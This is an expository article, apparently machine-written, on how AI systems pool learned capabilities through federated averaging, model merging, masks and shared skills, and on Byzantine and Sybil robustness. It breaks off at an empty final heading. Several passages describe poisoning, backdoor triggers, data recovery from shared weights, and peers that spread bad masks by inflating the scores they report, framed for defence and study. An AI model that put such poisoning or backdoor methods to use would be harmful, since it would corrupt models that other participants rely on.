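# Sharing learned capabilities among AI systems with different objectives and untrusted contributors

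## What do AI systems share when they pool what they have learned?

Most current AI systems consist of a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the system does some task well. Pooling means combining what several systems have learned separately. The participants may be hospitals, drug companies, banks, or AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, often with software tools) with different owners. Each participant contributes to a pool, which can be a shared model, a set of models or a library, and uses what the others contribute. In federated learning, the best-known form, participants train one model together by sending changes to its parameters without sharing their data. Model merging combines the parameters of models that their owners trained separately. Some agents also exchange written skills, which are procedures that another agent can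 load and follow.

### A model with one parameter

The basic terms are easiest to see in a model small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose it predicts how many hours an operation will last by multiplying the width of a tumour in centimetres, *x*, by a single parameter, *w*. Hospital A has one past case, a 2 cm tumour that took 6 hours. If *w* is 1, the model predicts 2 hours, which is 4 too few.

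A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does, and a participant's objective is the loss it wants to make small. A common choice is the squared error, where *y* is the true duration:

$$L(w) = (wx - y)^2$$

For hospital A the loss is 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current value of *w*:

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = 2x(wx - y)$$

A's gradient is −16, which is negative because the loss falls as *w* rises. Training moves *w* a short way against the gradient. With a step size of 0.05, A changes *w* by +0.8, which is A's update. The loss drops to 5.76, and further rounds bring *w* towards 3, where the loss is zero. A model with billions of parameters works the same way, except that its gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and its update is a list of the same length.

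Now hospital B joins. Its 2 cm case took 4 hours, so starting from *w* = 1 its update is +0.4. A server averages the two updates to get +0.6 and sends both hospitals a model with *w* = 1.6. Neither hospital has shared a patient record. The formula that combines the updates is called the aggregation rule, and here it is the mean. If A and B keep repeating this process, *w* settles at 2.5. The model then predicts 5 hours for a 2 cm tumour, which is an hour too few for A and an hour too many for B.

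### What can travel

Participants can send things other than updates, and what the receiver can check depends a good deal on what they send.

| What a participant shares | What it consists of | What the receiver can check |
|---|---|---|
| Update | A change to every parameter of a common model | Its size, direction and distance from other updates, but not the data or computation behind it |
| Whole model | All the parameters | Its answers on any test the receiver can run |
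| Adapter | A small set of extra parameters for a model the receiver already has | The same tests, with and without the adapter |
| Outputs | A model's answers, or the probabilities it gives to possible answers | Each answer singly, but not the model behind them |
| Rollouts | Records of an agent's attempts at a task | Every step, and the result if the receiver can replay the task |
| Written skills | Instructions, often with code | All of the text and code, but not how every agent will act on it |

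Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, pointed out that when machines train a model jointly, none can check whether another computed its update correctly on real data. An update can still reveal the data behind it. In the toy example, a server that receives +0.4 from B can work out that *x*(*y* − *x*) equals 4, and if it also has the tumour's width, 2 cm, it can calculate the length of the operation. The calculation is harder with real models, but Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Optimization*, cite several attacks that recover training text from shared weights. A standard protection is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. This also hides bad updates among the good ones, and Yang and colleagues list the tension between confidentiality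 and checking as an open question.

An adapter is a set of weights that changes how a large model behaves, and its owner can share it without sharing the large model. The receiver can attach it, test it and remove it. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) describes a method that takes the weights of a LoRA, a common type of adapter, and recovers the text of the skill document compiled into them. A firm that shares an adapter made from a confidential procedure may therefore be revealing the procedure.

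A participant can also keep its model's parameters private and share only the model's answers. Another participant can then train its own model on those answers, a method called distillation. This works even if the two models have quite different internal designs, because only answers pass between them. The receiver can also discard any answer that looks wrong.

Rollouts contain much more: what an agent saw at each step, what it did and what feedback it got. Organisations are least likely to share them, because they are full of user data, business rules and details of private tools. It is also not obvious how to learn from them. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) compares several approaches on 749 software tasks. The model solved 5.3% of the tasks unaided and 76.4% with experience of the task in its context, the text it reads before answering. It solved only 8.0% after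 being trained directly on the recorded attempts, but 51.4% after the benefit of the experience was distilled into its parameters. So a complete record of attempts may transfer less capability than its size suggests, and how much it transfers depends on how the receiver uses it.

Yang and colleagues give the example of banks whose agents verify the identity of business customers. The banks might share a written skill with these steps: recognise the licence, query the registry, compare the legal representative, and escalate if they do not match. Such text takes little data to send. Yang and colleagues put updates to a skill library at 0.1 to 0.3 megabytes per run, against about 76 megabytes per round for one type of adapter, though the figures come from different systems and are only roughly comparable. But readable text creates risks for both the sender and the recipient. It can contain a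 private record word for word, while an attacker would have to invert an adapter update to recover one. A description that an agent loads also acts as an instruction to that agent. And a claim can be easy to read but false. *OpenKAGE* (2026), a system that merges the written experience of a group of agents, admits unconfirmed claims to its pool, where they await corroboration.

### Why pool at all

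The best evidence for pooling comes from medicine, where data often cannot be moved. Glioblastoma, a brain tumour, has an incidence of about 3 in 100,000 people, so no single hospital sees enough cases to train a model that works elsewhere. Privacy law, data ownership and storage limits make it hard to collect the scans in one place. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 6,314 patients at 71 sites, in which a shared model was trained without moving the scans. On patients from sites that had taken no part in the training, the model outlined the tumour core, the part relevant to surgery, 27% better (by a standard measure of overlap) than a public model trained on 231 cases.

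That baseline somewhat overstates the benefit of pooling, because a large hospital could have beaten the public model alone. The 71-site model had no statistically significant advantage over a combination of four models that the largest sites had each trained separately, though combining those models is also pooling on a small scale.

Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues (2026), in *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, made a more direct comparison. They trained one set of models to predict outcomes after anal cancer on 1,428 patients at 14 centres, and another on the 210 patients at one centre. They scored the models by how often they ranked two patients' risk in the right order, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On 277 patients from two outside centres, the 14-centre model scored 0.72 for survival and the single-centre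 model 0.60. The gap was smaller for control of the tumour at its original site, at 0.75 against 0.70. A different single centre might have produced a better model, but the result is consistent with the expectation that learning from more centres improves predictions.

Hospitals keep joining such schemes. Four American cancer centres opened a platform in October 2025 that covers about a million patients, according to TechTarget's *CAIA turns to federated learning, AI agents for cancer research*. Companies also avoid moving their data because they compete. Nine drug companies work together on AI for structural biology through a network run by Apheris, and none discloses its data to the others, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026). This account comes from a business partner and gives no figures for what the nine have gained.

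Computing power is another motive for pooling. Blanchard and colleagues mention that Google reportedly used 16,000 processors in 2012 to train an image classifier. Google was one company using its own machines, but separate owners could have the same reason to combine theirs. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (SinapisAI team, 2026) lists computation among the resources that privacy, ownership and communication limits can keep separate.

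With agents, experience is another reason to share. One bank's agent might learn, after many failures, that it must standardise the spelling of foreign names before looking them up in a registry. Another bank's agent could use that knowledge without seeing any of the first bank's customer records. More computing power would not have supplied this knowledge, because the first agent gained it by trying things in a particular setting.

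### Honest differences, faults and attacks

In the hospital example, B is an honest participant whose patients differ from A's, and its objective could differ too. Suppose B uses the predictions to schedule its operating theatres, and an overrun harms it more than an idle hour. It would then choose a loss that counts underestimates more heavily, and even on A's own patient, at *w* = 1, it would compute a larger update than A does. Researchers call such differences among honest participants heterogeneity, and measure it by how far the participants' gradients diverge. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, observes that heterogeneity often makes the shared model a compromise that serves many users badly, like the 5-hour prediction that suits neither hospital. Rostami, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Distributed Lifelong Learning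 for Collective Knowledge Acquisition*, studied agents that each face their own tasks. Sharing can help such agents if their tasks are related, but if a method gets the relationships wrong, they can perform worse than if they had learned separately, which is called negative transfer.

Hospital C has the same objective as A, and its case also took 6 hours, but a clerk typed 60. C's update is therefore +11.6, which raises the mean of the three hospitals' updates to about +4.27. The new model predicts more than ten hours for a 2 cm tumour, so it serves both A and B worse than the model they started with.

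Something like this happened in the glioblastoma study, where one participant, Site 48, had trained on wrongly drawn tumour outlines. During training, the researchers could catch and correct only errors that visibly lowered the shared model's overall score. They found subtler ones afterwards by looking for sites where the model scored oddly low. Site 48 did not measurably harm the shared model, but its errors were easy to dilute among 71 sites. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, notes that the federations in a standard set of real medical datasets have between two and six members, and that faulty hardware, badly calibrated scanners and mislabelled cases can corrupt their updates, as can break-ins. A mistake at one hospital out of four would be much harder to dilute.

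Hospital D, or whoever has broken into its computers, wants the shared model to fail. Poisoning means corrupting training data, updates or shared experience so that the resulting model or agent behaves worse. It may cause general damage or create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A tumour model with a backdoor could outline the tumour correctly on every ordinary scan but miss it on any scan that carries a certain small mark. Hospital A could test the model on all its own patients without detecting the backdoor.

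The standard theory puts C and D in the same class. A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything, through malice or malfunction, and whose identity nobody else knows. The term comes from work on distributed computing in 1982, and *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) lists software bugs, hardware defects, lost messages and hacked machines as causes, with poisoned data as a special case. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) gives a formal definition. In simplified notation, with *f* for the loss and *z* for an example from participant *k*'s data, the gradient *g* that the server receives from *k* is

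$$g_k = \begin{cases} \nabla f(w; z) & \text{if } k \text{ is loyal} \\ \text{any value at all} & \text{if } k \text{ is Byzantine} \end{cases}$$

A Byzantine participant may send any value, whether through malice or by mistake, so a defence that holds against the worst possible value also holds against a clerical error. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if the server combines updates by any weighted average with fixed, nonzero weights, a single Byzantine participant can make the result any value it chooses.

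Hospital B is hard to classify under this scheme. By the formula it is honest, since it sends the true gradient of its own loss on its own data. But Blanchard and colleagues assume in their proofs that all honest participants draw their data from the same source, and they list biases in how data are spread among the machines as a possible cause of Byzantine failure. On that reading, a hospital with unusual patients would count as faulty.

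If one more hospital joins in the first round, when *w* is still 1, and sends an update of −0.3, the update could come from a clinic with a quick technique, whose 2 cm operations take half an hour. It could also come from a hospital whose clerk typed 0.5 hours instead of 5, or from a rival who wanted everyone's operating theatres to overrun. If the pool drops the update, it may lose the only participant that knows about the quick technique. If the pool keeps it, the other hospitals may be planning their days around an error or a lie. What can a participant gain from contributors who do not share its objective and whom it cannot trust? Gain, as Yang and colleagues define it, is how well the participant's system does on its own tasks after pooling, minus how well it would have done alone.

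## How do federated, consensus-based and merging methods work, and what do they assume?

When hospitals A and B trained their one-parameter model together, each took one small step before the server averaged the results. Exchanging parameters after every step is slow over ordinary internet connections. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed that participants take many steps between exchanges, and named the approach federated learning, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

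### Federated averaging

Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. The server picks some participants at random and sends them the current parameters, *w*.
2. Each chosen participant *k* trains on its own data, starting from *w*, and ends up with its own version, *w*ₖ.
3. Each sends *w*ₖ to the server, or just the change from *w*, which amounts to the same thing.
4. The server takes the mean, weighted by how many examples each participant has:

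$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

Here *n*ₖ is the number of examples that participant *k* has, and *n* is the total for the round.

Suppose A now has three past cases, all 2 cm tumours that took 6 hours, while B still has one, which took 4 hours. Both start at *w* = 1 and take two local steps with a step size of 0.05. A's parameter goes from 1 to 1.8 to 2.28, and B's from 1 to 1.4 to 1.64. The server computes ¾ × 2.28 + ¼ × 1.64 = 2.12. After many rounds *w* settles at 2.75, and the model predicts 5.5 hours for a 2 cm tumour. That is half an hour too short for A and an hour and a half too long for B. With equal weights *w* settled at 2.5, so A has pulled the model towards its own patients by having more of them. The server has no access to A's records, so it also has to trust the number of cases A reports.

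McMahan and colleagues reported that extra local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, compared with averaging after every step. But local training can change the final *w*. Suppose each hospital has one case, and B's is now a 1 cm tumour that took 2 hours. B's best *w* is still 2, but its loss rises more slowly than A's as *w* moves away from its best value. Averaging after every step leads to 2.8, the *w* with the lowest average loss. If each hospital instead trains until it reaches its own best *w*, the server averages 3 and 2 and gets 2.5.

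### Agreement without a server

When a group has no server that everyone trusts, each participant can exchange parameters with a few neighbours and replace its own with the average of its own and theirs. Suppose A talks only to B, and B talks to both A and hospital E, where a 2 cm tumour takes 8 hours. They start with their own best values, which are 3 for A, 2 for B and 4 for E. After one exchange they hold 2.5, 3 and 3, and after two they hold 2.75, 2.83 and 3. Eventually all three hold about 2.86, although A and E never exchange values directly.

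The result is lower than 3, the plain mean of 3, 2 and 4, because B has more neighbours than the others, which gives its value more influence. The hospitals can correct this by moving the values of each linked pair towards each other by equal amounts. This keeps the sum of the values constant, so everyone ends at 3. The problem is harder if E ignores its neighbours and keeps sending 4, because A and B keep averaging until both drift to 4. E's value is not extreme, so no single message would look faulty.

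Rostami and colleagues used a more elaborate kind of agreement in CoLLA, their method for agents that learn one task after another. Because the agents' tasks differ, they do not try to agree on a finished model. They agree on a dictionary, a matrix *L* whose columns serve as reusable ingredients. An agent builds its parameters for task *t* from a few of these columns:

$$\theta^{(t)} = L\,s^{(t)}$$

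The list *s* gives how much of each column to use, and most of its entries are zero. Agents exchange their copies of *L*, but not *s* or their data.

At each time step every agent receives a task, fits it, and finds *s*. It then adjusts its copy of *L* to suit the tasks it has seen so far, with a penalty for differing from its neighbours' copies. Each link between two agents, *i* and *j*, has a running total of their disagreement, *Z*, which grows after every exchange:

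$$Z \leftarrow Z + \rho\,(L_i - L_j)$$

The constant ρ sets how fast the total grows. The penalty for a persistent disagreement keeps increasing until the two copies match. Rostami and colleagues proved that the copies converge under certain conditions, including that all agents work in step and the network connects them all. They also assumed that a single hidden dictionary suits every agent's tasks.

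A 2018 study compared CoLLA with the same kind of learner working alone, and measured how much an agent's initial performance on a new task improved because of what it had learned before. For 19 agents that predicted customers' ratings of computers, the improvement was 51.4% with communication and 38.0% without. For six agents that predicted London pupils' exam scores, communication made almost no difference (29.6% against 29.3%). It also added little on the land mine task (6.9% against 6.2%) and the facial expression task (40.9% against 38.7%). These results, from simple linear models, suggest that the value of sharing depended heavily on the problem.

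### Agreement on answers

Averaging parameters requires every participant's model to have the same set of parameters, but often they differ. *Advances in Robust Federated Learning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of participants who all want to recognise handwritten digits but use different kinds of network because their data or computers differ. The networks' parameters differ in number and meaning, so they cannot be sensibly averaged.

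Federated distillation avoids the problem by averaging the models' answers. Suppose hospitals A and B each have a model that estimates the chance that an operation will overrun. They agree on a set of invented patients and run their models on it. For one of these patients, A's model gives 90% and B's gives 50%. The server returns the average, 70%, and each hospital trains its model to answer closer to 70% for that patient, while continuing to train on its real cases. They do this for all the invented patients and repeat the process over many rounds.

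The hospitals now need suitable inputs rather than compatible parameters. If the invented patients include no children, A will learn little from B's experience with children. The two hospitals' answers must also mean the same thing. If A counts an operation as overrunning after ten minutes and B after an hour, then 70% is the average of two different quantities.

When participants distrust each other, sharing answers has one advantage over sharing parameter updates: it limits how far a liar can shift each result. A probability must lie between 0 and 100%, so one liar among four equally weighted participants can shift the average on any question by at most 25 percentage points. Parameter updates have no such natural limit. But the liar can shift the average on every question, and the others will then train on those averages.

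### Combining finished models

Two owners may each have finished training before they think of pooling. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, studied models that had all started as copies of one general model. Each owner then fine-tuned a copy, which means training it further on a particular task. Subtracting the original parameters from the fine-tuned ones gives a task vector, τ, and anyone can add several task vectors to the original model:

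$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,(\tau_1 + \tau_2 + \dots)$$

The number λ scales the sum. Ilharco and colleagues chose it by trying the merged model on data they had kept out of training.

The hospitals' model shows why adding task vectors might not work. Starting from *w* = 1, A's finished model has *w* = 3 and B's has *w* = 2, so their task vectors are +2 and +1. Adding both gives *w* = 4 and a prediction of 8 hours, which is worse for both A and B than either finished model. Setting λ to ½ gives *w* = 2.5, the ordinary average of the two models. Addition can preserve both skills only if they depend mostly on different parameters, or more exactly, different directions in parameter space. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the requirement that task vectors be roughly at right angles to one another as a critical assumption.

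The assumption held fairly well for the image models that Ilharco and colleagues tested. They fine-tuned a model on eight tasks, including recognising cars, traffic signs and satellite images. Merging two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models, and the best merger of all eight kept 91.2%. Most pairs of task vectors were nearly at right angles, and the largest exceptions were between similar tasks, such as different kinds of digit recognition. Subtracting a vector also worked. They trained a small language model to produce toxic text, and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model cut its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

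In a test closer to an open pool, they also took 427 compatible models from a public website and tried adding each one's task vector to their own text models. Even with the best addition for each of four tasks, average performance rose only from 78.1 to 78.6. Most of these models were presumably of little use for the tasks, though choosing by test result at least prevented them from doing much harm.

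### Sharing masks

Another approach keeps skills separate, so participants never have to average them. All agents can start with the same network of random parameters and never change them. For each task, an agent learns a mask, a list of ones and zeros that switches each parameter on or off. If the parameters are 3, −1 and 2, the mask 1, 0, 1 turns them into 3, 0 and 2. Another agent with the same network can load the mask and get the skill without disturbing what it has already learned.

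*Sharing Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Knowledge via Modulating Masks* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2023) describes L2D2-C, a system of this kind for agents that learn from rewards. An agent facing a task sends the others the task's identifier and its own current score. Agents that score at least 10% better reply, and the first agent requests the mask from whichever reports the highest score. It then continues training from that mask.

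The experiments used simulated navigation tasks. With 16 tasks to learn, groups of 4 and 12 agents at their peak scored roughly 4 and 12 times as much as a single agent at the same point in training. The advantage shrank as the single agent slowly learned all the tasks, and it was smaller when there were only three tasks. Twelve agents also use about twelve times as much computing power as one, so the group saved time but not necessarily computation. The system tolerated bad connections well. In one test, dropped connections cut the average number of queries an agent sent from 2,706 to 136, but the average number of masks it received fell only from 28 to 16.

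L2D2-C needed someone to label the tasks so that agents could tell when they were facing the same one. *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025) later removed this requirement with a system called MOSAIC. Each agent summarises its recent observations, actions and rewards as a list of numbers, and requests masks only from peers whose summaries resemble its own and whose rewards are higher. It then combines these masks with its own and learns through further training how much weight to give each.

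| Simulated benchmark | Number of tasks | Total return with sharing | Total return without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image sequences | 28 | 26.0 | 9.6 |
| MiniHack | 14 | 9.04 | 3.96 |
| MiniGrid | 14 | 11.67 | 10.78 |

On the image sequences, agents working alone failed at 18 of the 28 tasks on average, and agents that shared failed at two. The hardest tasks gave a reward so rarely that an agent could hardly ever find it by chance. Agents with easier versions solved theirs first, and their masks gave the others a starting point. The benchmark contained four families of related tasks, which is close to ideal for sharing. Removing the similarity check lowered the total on the image sequences from 26.0 to 20.1. On MiniGrid the final gain was small, but the sharing agents reached 75% of the maximum return in 119 rounds of training instead of 291. All of these agents were honest, so the results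 are weak evidence about a pool with hostile members.

### What the methods assume

| Assumption | Which methods need it |
|---|---|
| Compatible parameters | Federated averaging, neighbour averaging, CoLLA, task arithmetic and masks. Sharing answers requires common inputs instead. |
| A common objective | Federated averaging and neighbour averaging. Sharing answers requires them to mean the same thing. CoLLA, task arithmetic and masks allow different tasks under conditions. |
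| A bounded number of bad participants | Every method that combines contributions. Plain averaging of parameters tolerates none. |
| Identities that nobody can multiply at will | Any rule that counts participants, such as a median or a vote. |
| A way to judge contributions | Task arithmetic, to choose what to add and how to scale it, and masks, to choose whose to load. The other methods can run without one, but then accept whatever arrives. |

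### Why averaging needs a common start

McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise digits, giving each network its own 600 images. Averaging the two networks' parameters produced a network that performed badly if the pair had started from different random parameters, but one that did better on the full training set than either original if they had started from the same ones.

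Suppose a network predicts the length of an operation in hours from the tumour's width in centimetres and the number of earlier operations the patient has had. It has two internal units, called neurons. Neuron 1 passes on the width, neuron 2 passes on the number of earlier operations, and the output is 3 times neuron 1 plus neuron 2. For a 2 cm tumour and no earlier operations, the prediction is 6 hours. A second network has the neurons in the opposite order, so neuron 1 passes on the number of earlier operations, neuron 2 passes on the width, and the output is neuron 1 plus 3 times neuron 2. Both networks give the same prediction for every patient.

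In the averaged network, each neuron computes half the width plus half the number of operations, and the output is twice neuron 1 plus twice neuron 2. This network predicts 4 hours for the same patient, whereas averaging the two original networks' predictions would still give 6. Averaging the parameters produced a worse network, even though the originals had identical skills, because parameters in matching positions had different functions.

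Researchers measure this damage with the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines for two networks, Θ_A and Θ_B, of about equal quality:

$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\Theta_A + \lambda\Theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\Theta_A) + L(\Theta_B)\big)$$

The barrier is the highest loss on the straight line between the two networks, minus their average loss. If the patient's operation took 6 hours, both networks have a squared error of 0 and their midpoint has 4, so the barrier is 4. The digit networks in the 2016 experiment had two layers of 200 neurons, and the neurons in each layer can be ordered in more than 10³⁷⁴ ways, so two networks that start from random weights have practically no chance of ending up with the same order.

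One remedy is to reorder the neurons of one network until they match the other's. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) did this with two image networks trained from different random starts, and found no barrier between them afterwards. The method worked better for wider networks, which have more neurons in each layer. In narrower networks, *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found no reordering that removed the barrier. A pool usually has more than two members, but *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the evidence only supports matching networks in pairs. Reordering the neurons of networks B and C to match A does not guarantee that B and C match each other.

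Neurons can differ in scale as well as order. In the example, multiplying neuron 1's input by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But averaging the original and rescaled networks produces a network that predicts about 18 hours for the 2 cm tumour. A larger factor makes the error larger, and *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the barrier can be arbitrarily large for a common class of networks.

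More recent work has weakened the requirement somewhat. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that, even without reordering, the average of the networks steadily improved as the networks got wider, until it performed as well as the originals. Still, a common start takes far fewer resources when participants can arrange it. Federated averaging provides one in every round, because the server sends everyone the same parameters before they train. Task arithmetic relies on a common original model, and masks rely on a common frozen network. Participants with a different model therefore cannot take part, which Nath and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of MOSAIC.

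### Guessing how many participants are bad

One Byzantine participant can move a plain average anywhere, so a server may use a robust rule, such as discarding the highest and lowest few values for each parameter and averaging the rest. The server must choose how many values to discard based on how many participants it assumes are Byzantine. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyzes what happens when that assumption is wrong. In the paper, *f* is the true number of Byzantine participants out of *n*, and *f̂* is the number the server assumes.

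If the guess is too low, there may be no limit to the error. A server that discards one value from each end will still average in the second of two absurdly high ones. If the guess is right or too high, the error stays bounded, but it may never reach zero. In the worst case the squared gradient that remains, averaged over the rounds, is at least

$$\frac{\hat f\,G^2}{n - f - \hat f}$$

however long training goes on, where *G*² bounds how far the honest participants' gradients differ. With 16 participants, four of them Byzantine, this floor is 0.5*G*² if the server correctly assumes four, and 1.4*G*² if it assumes seven.

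Chen and colleagues also ran the experiment, with 16 participants training an image classifier. The Byzantine participants sent random noise. The classifier had ten categories, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Number the server assumed | None bad, similar data | None bad, very different data | Four bad, similar data | Four bad, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 65.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
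| 3 | 78.3% | 51.9% | 25.7% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 77.9% | 48.5% | 75.8% | 54.6% |
| 7 | 77.9% | 43.4% | 74.0% | 43.7% |

When participants have similar data, it is clearly better to overestimate the number of malicious participants than to underestimate it. Assuming seven when there are none lowers accuracy by about two percentage points, while assuming three when there are four lowers it by 50. When participants' data are very different, assuming seven when there are none lowers accuracy by 22 points, a third of what the pool would otherwise have had. With 16 participants, taking the median of each parameter loses as much accuracy as assuming seven, because the median averages the two values left after discarding seven from each end.

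### Multiplying identities

Even a correct guess about how many people are dishonest may not help, because one person can register many accounts. Suppose a pool of 16 participants can tolerate four bad ones and has only one. If that one registers four more accounts, the pool has five bad participants, and the guarantee no longer applies. If it controls 15 accounts, as many as the honest participants, half of the pool is bad, and no rule for combining updates can bound the error. Researchers call this the Sybil problem.

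Plain federated averaging is less sensitive than the robust rules to one contributor posing as several. Suppose hospital A, with its three identical cases, poses as three hospitals with one case each. All three send 2.28 and hospital B sends 1.64. The weighted mean is still 2.12, because the weights follow the number of cases, but the median rises from 1.96 to 2.28 and B's value no longer affects it. A could still get more weight under plain averaging by claiming to have more cases.

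Hospitals in a consortium can check each other's legal identity and sign a contract, which is harder to do in an open pool. McMahan and colleagues point out that averaging does not require the server to know who sent an update, so phones could send updates through an anonymity network. That protects the phones' owners, but the server cannot tell how many owners sent the updates. L2D2-C identifies an agent by its network address and port number, and agents add any newcomer that contacts them to their lists. One computer can legitimately run several agents, so counting addresses does not show how many owners there are.

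### Judging contributions

An attacker may not need many identities to spread a bad mask in L2D2-C, because agents take the mask from whichever peer reports the highest score and cannot verify that score before loading the mask. MOSAIC also relies on reported rewards to select masks, though further training can reduce the weight of a mask that does not help. Until then, agents that perform poorly are the most exposed. An agent with zero reward starts by giving half of the total weight to other agents' masks, while one that earns 80% of the maximum reward gives them 10%. Nath and colleagues warn that flawed or misaligned policies could spread quickly through such a system.

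A pool could test contributions itself, as Ilharco and colleagues did with the models they downloaded and some open training projects do, such as the one behind the language model Covenant-72B. The pool would need test data, and Chen and colleagues note that a server's test examples may resemble the participants' private data, which would raise the privacy concerns that federated learning is meant to avoid.

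A test also has to measure something that the participants care about. In federated averaging, the server minimises a weighted average of the participants' losses, and a model can have a low average loss while being off by an hour and a half for hospital B. MOSAIC compares different agents' rewards directly, which only makes sense if they earn rewards for similar things. If one delivery robot is rewarded for speed and another for not breaking anything, both may score 0.9, and a third robot cannot tell from those scores whose mask to load.

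## When does pooling help participants whose objectives differ?

Pooling can leave an honest participant worse off even when everyone else in the pool is honest. The extra examples make a model less dependent on chance, but some of them describe other participants' problems. We can calculate which effect is larger in a simple case with two hospitals and one number to estimate.

### More cases, but some of the wrong ones

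Hospitals A and B each want to know the average length of a routine operation at their own site. The true averages differ by *d* minutes, and neither hospital knows *d*. Each has records of *n* operations, and operation lengths have variance σ² at both sites.

If A works alone, it takes the average of its own records, and its expected squared error is σ²/*n*. If the hospitals pool, they average 2*n* records, which halves the error due to chance. But the result now centres on the midpoint between the two true averages. That is *d*/2 away from what either hospital wants, which adds *d*²/4 to the squared error. Pooling therefore pays only if

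$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2n} + \frac{d^2}{4} < \frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d^2 < \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose σ² is 100, so that an operation typically runs about 10 minutes over or under the average.

| Records per hospital | Squared error alone | Squared error pooled, if *d* is 3 minutes | Largest *d* at which pooling pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.25 | 4.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.45 minutes |

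Pooling records helps two hospitals whose averages differ by 3 minutes when each has only ten records, but it makes their errors 23 times as large when each has a thousand.

If A has 10 records and B has 1,000, with *d* still at 3 minutes and every record counting equally, pooling reduces A's squared error from 10 to 8.9 and B's from 0.1 to 0.0999. A gains about 10,000 times as much as B, so B has almost no reason to join, even though it supplies nearly all the data.

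The difference between the hospitals does harm only because they do not know its size. If A knew that B's operations take exactly 3 minutes longer, it could subtract 3 from each of B's records and use them all. The hospitals could estimate *d* by comparing their recorded averages, but those would differ by chance even if the true averages were the same. The variance of that chance difference is 2σ²/*n*, which is also the limit on *d*². So pooling helps only when the real difference is smaller than the one chance would typically produce, and hospitals near the limit cannot easily tell whether pooling would help.

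*A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version. The theorem covers *m* participants with *N* examples in total, where *R*² is the average squared distance of their best parameters from the common centre (*d*²/4 for A and B). Up to constant factors, federated averaging has error at most about 1/*N* + *R*², and training alone has error at most about *m*/*N*. In the worst case, no method can beat the better of these two by more than a constant factor. A participant can therefore train both ways and keep whichever model does better on its own test data.

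The proof assumes that participants have similar amounts of data and that each loss has a single lowest point. The second assumption does not hold for neural networks. A constant-factor improvement, such as halving the error, can also matter a good deal in practice. There is still room for methods between pooling everything and pooling nothing.

### Who stays in the pool

A hospital that can choose its partners also has to consider whether they would choose it. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, analysed this as a game in which each player wants the lowest expected error on its own cases. The players know how much data everyone has and roughly how much their true averages vary, but not whose is unusual. Writing *v* for the variance of the true averages, each of *M* players with *n* cases has an expected squared error of

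$$\frac{\sigma^2}{Mn} + v\,\frac{M-1}{M}$$

when they share one model. The first term falls as players join and the second rises. If *n* is below σ²/*v*, every newcomer helps everybody, and if *n* is above it, every newcomer hurts everybody.

An arrangement of players into groups is core-stable if no set of players could all do better by leaving their groups and forming a new one. When players all have the same amount of data and that amount is below the threshold, the only core-stable arrangement is a single pool. Above the threshold, everyone works alone. In Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, σ² = 10 and *v* = 1, so the threshold is 10 cases. Three hospitals with 5 cases each have an error of 1.3 together and 2 alone, so they stay in the pool. If each has 25 cases, the error is 0.8 together and 0.4 alone, so they leave it.

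It gets more interesting when two of the hospitals are small and one is large:

| Arrangement | Error of each small hospital (5 cases) | Error of the large hospital (25 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| All alone | 2 | 0.4 |
| The small ones together, the large one alone | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| One small one with the large one | 1.72 for the partner, 2 for the other | 0.39 |
| All together | 1.55 | 0.41 |

The large hospital would most like to pool with just one small hospital. But each small hospital would rather pool with the other small one, because the large hospital's cases would dominate a shared model. Only the pairing of the two small hospitals is core-stable, so the hospital with the most data is left out.

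Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, proved a limit on how much self-interest could harm the group as a whole. The total error of a stable arrangement, weighting each player by its amount of data, is at most nine times the lowest possible total. There is no such limit when everyone is forced into one pool or kept apart. To find the best arrangement, a coordinator can start with everyone alone and add players to one group from the smallest upwards, stopping before the first player that would lose by joining. In the example, this gives the second row of the table, which is also the stable arrangement, though the best and stable arrangements are not always the same.

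### Mixing the shared model with one's own

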